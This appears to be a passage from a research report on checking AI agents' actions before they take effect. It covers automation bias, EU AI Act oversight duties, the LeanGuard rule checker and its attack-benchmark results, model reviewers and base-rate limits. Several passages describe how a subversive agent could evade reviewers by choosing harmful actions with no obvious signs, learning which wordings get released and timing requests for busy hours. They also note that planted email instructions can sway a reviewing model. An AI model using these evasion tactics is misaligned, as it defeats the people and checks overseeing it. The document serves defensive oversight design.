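| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An agent's request is also a recommendation, and it often comes with reasons that may not help the reviewer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine, explanations of an AI's advice do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when the advice is harder to check. The admission layer can make checking easier by showing the supplier's account number from the directory next to the one in the request. It could also hide the agent's explanation until the manager has compared the two numbers.

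### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The consolidated text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to deliver the system in a form that enables the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

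- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These duties do not require anyone to review an action before it takes effect. A company could meet the duty about stopping with a button that someone presses after the money has been sent. The article also sets no minimum accuracy for reviewers. It requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the radiologists' results suggest that even long experience leaves much of the bias in place.

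The part of Article 14 closest to an admission layer is its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Under this form of separation of duty, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

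An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, and the duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2028 for other high-risk systems, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

### Fixed rules and LeanGuard

Checking actions against rules avoids reviewer fatigue and habituation, but an error in the rule-checking program can let a forbidden action through every time. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk by writing both the rules and the program that applies them in Lean, which also checks the proofs for *Proof-Carrying Contracts*.

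LeanGuard examines each tool call before it runs, using three kinds of rules. Applied to the invoice agent, they might be:

- A *permit* makes a class of actions possible at all, such as paying suppliers. LeanGuard refuses any action without one.
- A *requirement* adds a condition, such as that a manager has confirmed this exact payment.
- A *forbid* blocks an action outright, such as changing the list of approvers.

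If D(c) is the decision on a call in the context c, which includes the call's details, the current records and earlier events, then D(c) = allow exactly when

some permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and no check ends in an error.

A broad permit therefore cannot override an unmet requirement. The condition about errors matters when data are missing. Suppose a rule requires that the supplier not be on a blocked list, and the list fails to load. LeanGuard refuses the payment, whereas a program that treated the missing list as empty would release it.

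Rules can also refer to the past. One operator tests whether something has happened, such as the warehouse confirming delivery. Another tests whether a condition has held since some event, such as whether the account number has stayed the same since the manager checked it.

Sankar and colleagues define separately, in formal logic, what each rule means. Their soundness theorem states that, for every policy and every context c,

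if D(c) = allow, then c satisfies the policy's formal meaning.

The program that applies the rules therefore cannot release an action the written policy forbids. Lean checks the proof once, when the operator builds the policy. Unlike in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the agent does not have to prove anything about each call.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 simulated customer-service tasks with five models. Without it, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect in 1,390 runs. With it, none did, which follows from the design. Its effect on task completion is more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard, 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation, and 70.9% when its refusals identified the broken rule. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% is not statistically significant. This feedback helps a cooperative agent correct itself, but a subversive model would also learn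 from it what to change.

LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, from 57.9% to 5.9%. The policy let agents read records but not change anything, so completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The 289 attacks that still succeeded caused harm through the agent's written answers, such as a false bill amount, which LeanGuard does not check.

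### Correct rules and faithful observations

The theorem does not show whether the policy is a good one. Sankar and colleagues used an AI tool to draft rules from the written instructions and corrected them by hand, but the proofs cannot detect a rule that was left out. When the team audited runs that a model had flagged as breaking the instructions, they found several missing rules. For example, the instructions limited the total extra data a phone customer could buy, but the formal policy did not.

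LeanGuard also depends on accurate observations, as the gate in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* does. In the experiments, a separate model read the conversation and recorded, sometimes incorrectly, whether the customer had agreed. One recorded approval left out the customer's payment limit, and LeanGuard applied its rules correctly to that false record.

Rules about broad categories can also fail because an action is sorted into the wrong category. Yan used a language model to sort 120 tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting things. A user's ban on a category failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

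Ordinary users may also be reluctant to write decisive rules. One group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions (40%), which was 20 percentage points less than people who had no rules and reviewed each action separately. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison is not fully random, but it suggests that a company should have someone write decisive rules in advance.

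### A model as the reviewer

A rule about deleting records cannot easily account for whether the user wanted them deleted. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up my test data". The user asked for those records to be deleted, although the same command would be alarming in another context. A model can read the request and connect the deletion to it.

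Errico sorts actions into four classes. Some are always forbidden, such as deleting the firm's main database. Some are normally allowed but become suspicious in context, such as emailing an outsider just after reading customer records. Others are normally refused but make sense given the user's request. The rest are unclear, and the system should defer them until it has more information. Rules are enough for the always-forbidden class, whereas a model is most useful for interpreting the context. Kairos already uses a model to decide the cases its rules leave doubtful.

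Speed is a model's other advantage. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, far more than a person can read.

Nobody can prove how a model will decide, and a model can lack facts that a program can look up. In the LeanGuard experiments, the model that judged the runs wrongly objected in 18 cases where an agent had switched on a customer's roaming. It had not taken into account records showing that the phone line was abroad. In other cases, it caught agents breaking instructions that the formal policy did not include. The model and the formal policy made different kinds of mistakes, which is a good reason to use both.

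The reviewing model should also differ from the agent, so that the two do not share the same weaknesses. If it reads the same emails as the agent, it may also follow instructions planted in them. The operator can reduce this risk by giving the reviewing model the user's request, the proposed effect and verified records, and leaving out text from outside sources where possible.

Asking a person to decide on the actions a model doubts does not necessarily solve the problem. In another part of Yan's study, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and referred ten to people, including all seven excessive ones. The people blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than people who reviewed everything. Seven actions are too few for the model's perfect score to mean much, but the result still shows that people can approve an action the model has correctly flagged. An operator could instead block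 any action the model objects to unless the manager enters evidence against the objection, such as the number of the matching order.

### One harmful action in 10,000

Any reviewer who screens a large number of actions faces a base-rate problem. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful, and an automatic check wrongly holds 1% of the harmless ones. The number of harmless actions it holds is

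9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100.

Even if the check never misses a harmful action, a person has to look through about 100 harmless ones for each harmful one. More generally, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of harmful actions the check catches, and f the share of harmless actions it wrongly holds, then the chance that a held action is harmful is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.0001, s = 1 and f = 0.01, this is just under 1%. Reviewing the 100 false alarms at four minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes a day, and nearly all of those reviews would end in approval.

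People are bad at finding things that are this rare. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect among trained radiologists and airport screeners. If the effect were as large for payment requests, the person would release three in ten of the harmful payments that a perfect check had caught. Reading a request is different from searching an image, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

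This is difficult to correct through better working practices. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people slow down and having two people search together, but only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It mixed in short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, and also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among the real ones did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

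A more accurate check would help. If it wrongly held only 0.1% of harmless actions, the person would see about ten harmless actions for each harmful one. But the usual way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before holding an action, which makes the check miss more harmful ones.

### Sorting by reversibility

The operator can get around part of this trade-off by not applying the check to every action. Suppose the same 10,000 actions divide as follows:

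| Type of action | Actions a day | What the layer does | Harmless actions held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading permitted records | 7,000 | Releases them | 0 |
| Edits that the firm can restore | 2,800 | Releases them and keeps the old version | 0 |
| Payments, emails and other effects that are hard to undo | 200 | Checks each one | About 2 |

False alarms fall from 100 to two. If the day's harmful action is a payment, it is one of three held actions the person sees, so it is no longer a rare target.

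The operator could use some of the time saved to make the check stricter. If the check held 10% of the harmless payments and emails, it could act on much weaker signs of trouble, and the person would review about 20 false alarms a day, which would take 80 minutes.

But a harmful edit among the other 9,800 actions now takes effect without review, and someone has to notice it in time. An edit to the supplier directory belongs in the same class as the payments, even though the file is easy to restore, because the next payment may rely on it. Tools are also easy to misclassify, as Waghmare and Sufi's disagreements over their own labels show.

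With the load this small, each reviewer can handle the checks it does best. Rules automatically block payments to unknown accounts, and a model checks for payments that do not fit the task. The manager decides on the few that remain. Each request to the manager should state whether the firm could reverse the action, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. Anthropic similarly still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

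### Why test accuracy may not carry over to a subversive model

Most measurements of reviewers use harmful actions that a researcher planted or an agent proposed by mistake, and neither kind is designed to get past the reviewer. A planted command is often plainly dangerous and unrelated to the work around it. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily noticed errors with obvious signs but missed most of those without them. A subversive model would choose a harmful action without obvious signs, such as a plausible payment to a real supplier for goods that never arrived.

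A subversive model could also learn from the reviewer's decisions. If a reviewing model tended to release payments described as corrections to earlier ones, a mistaken agent would use that wording only occasionally, by chance, but a subversive model that discovered the weakness could use it every time, just as it could save its requests for busy hours.

Tests can also make reviewers look worse than they are. A paid tester has no money at stake and knows little about the project, whereas a manager may know every supplier by name. But harmful actions are easier to spot in tests, because tests usually contain far more of them than real work does. Nobody can tell from a test score alone which difference matters more in a particular firm.

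Rules are less exposed to this problem. LeanGuard's theorem covers every possible request, however persuasive the explanation that comes with it. This gives the operator the more definite task of looking for gaps in a written policy and in the records it relies on, though nobody can be sure of finding them all.

A better test of human or model reviewers would have someone who knows the review process write the harmful requests. That person would get many attempts and could study the reviewer's past decisions. The result would still depend on the tester's ingenuity, so a model better than the tester at deceiving reviewers could do more damage than the test predicts.
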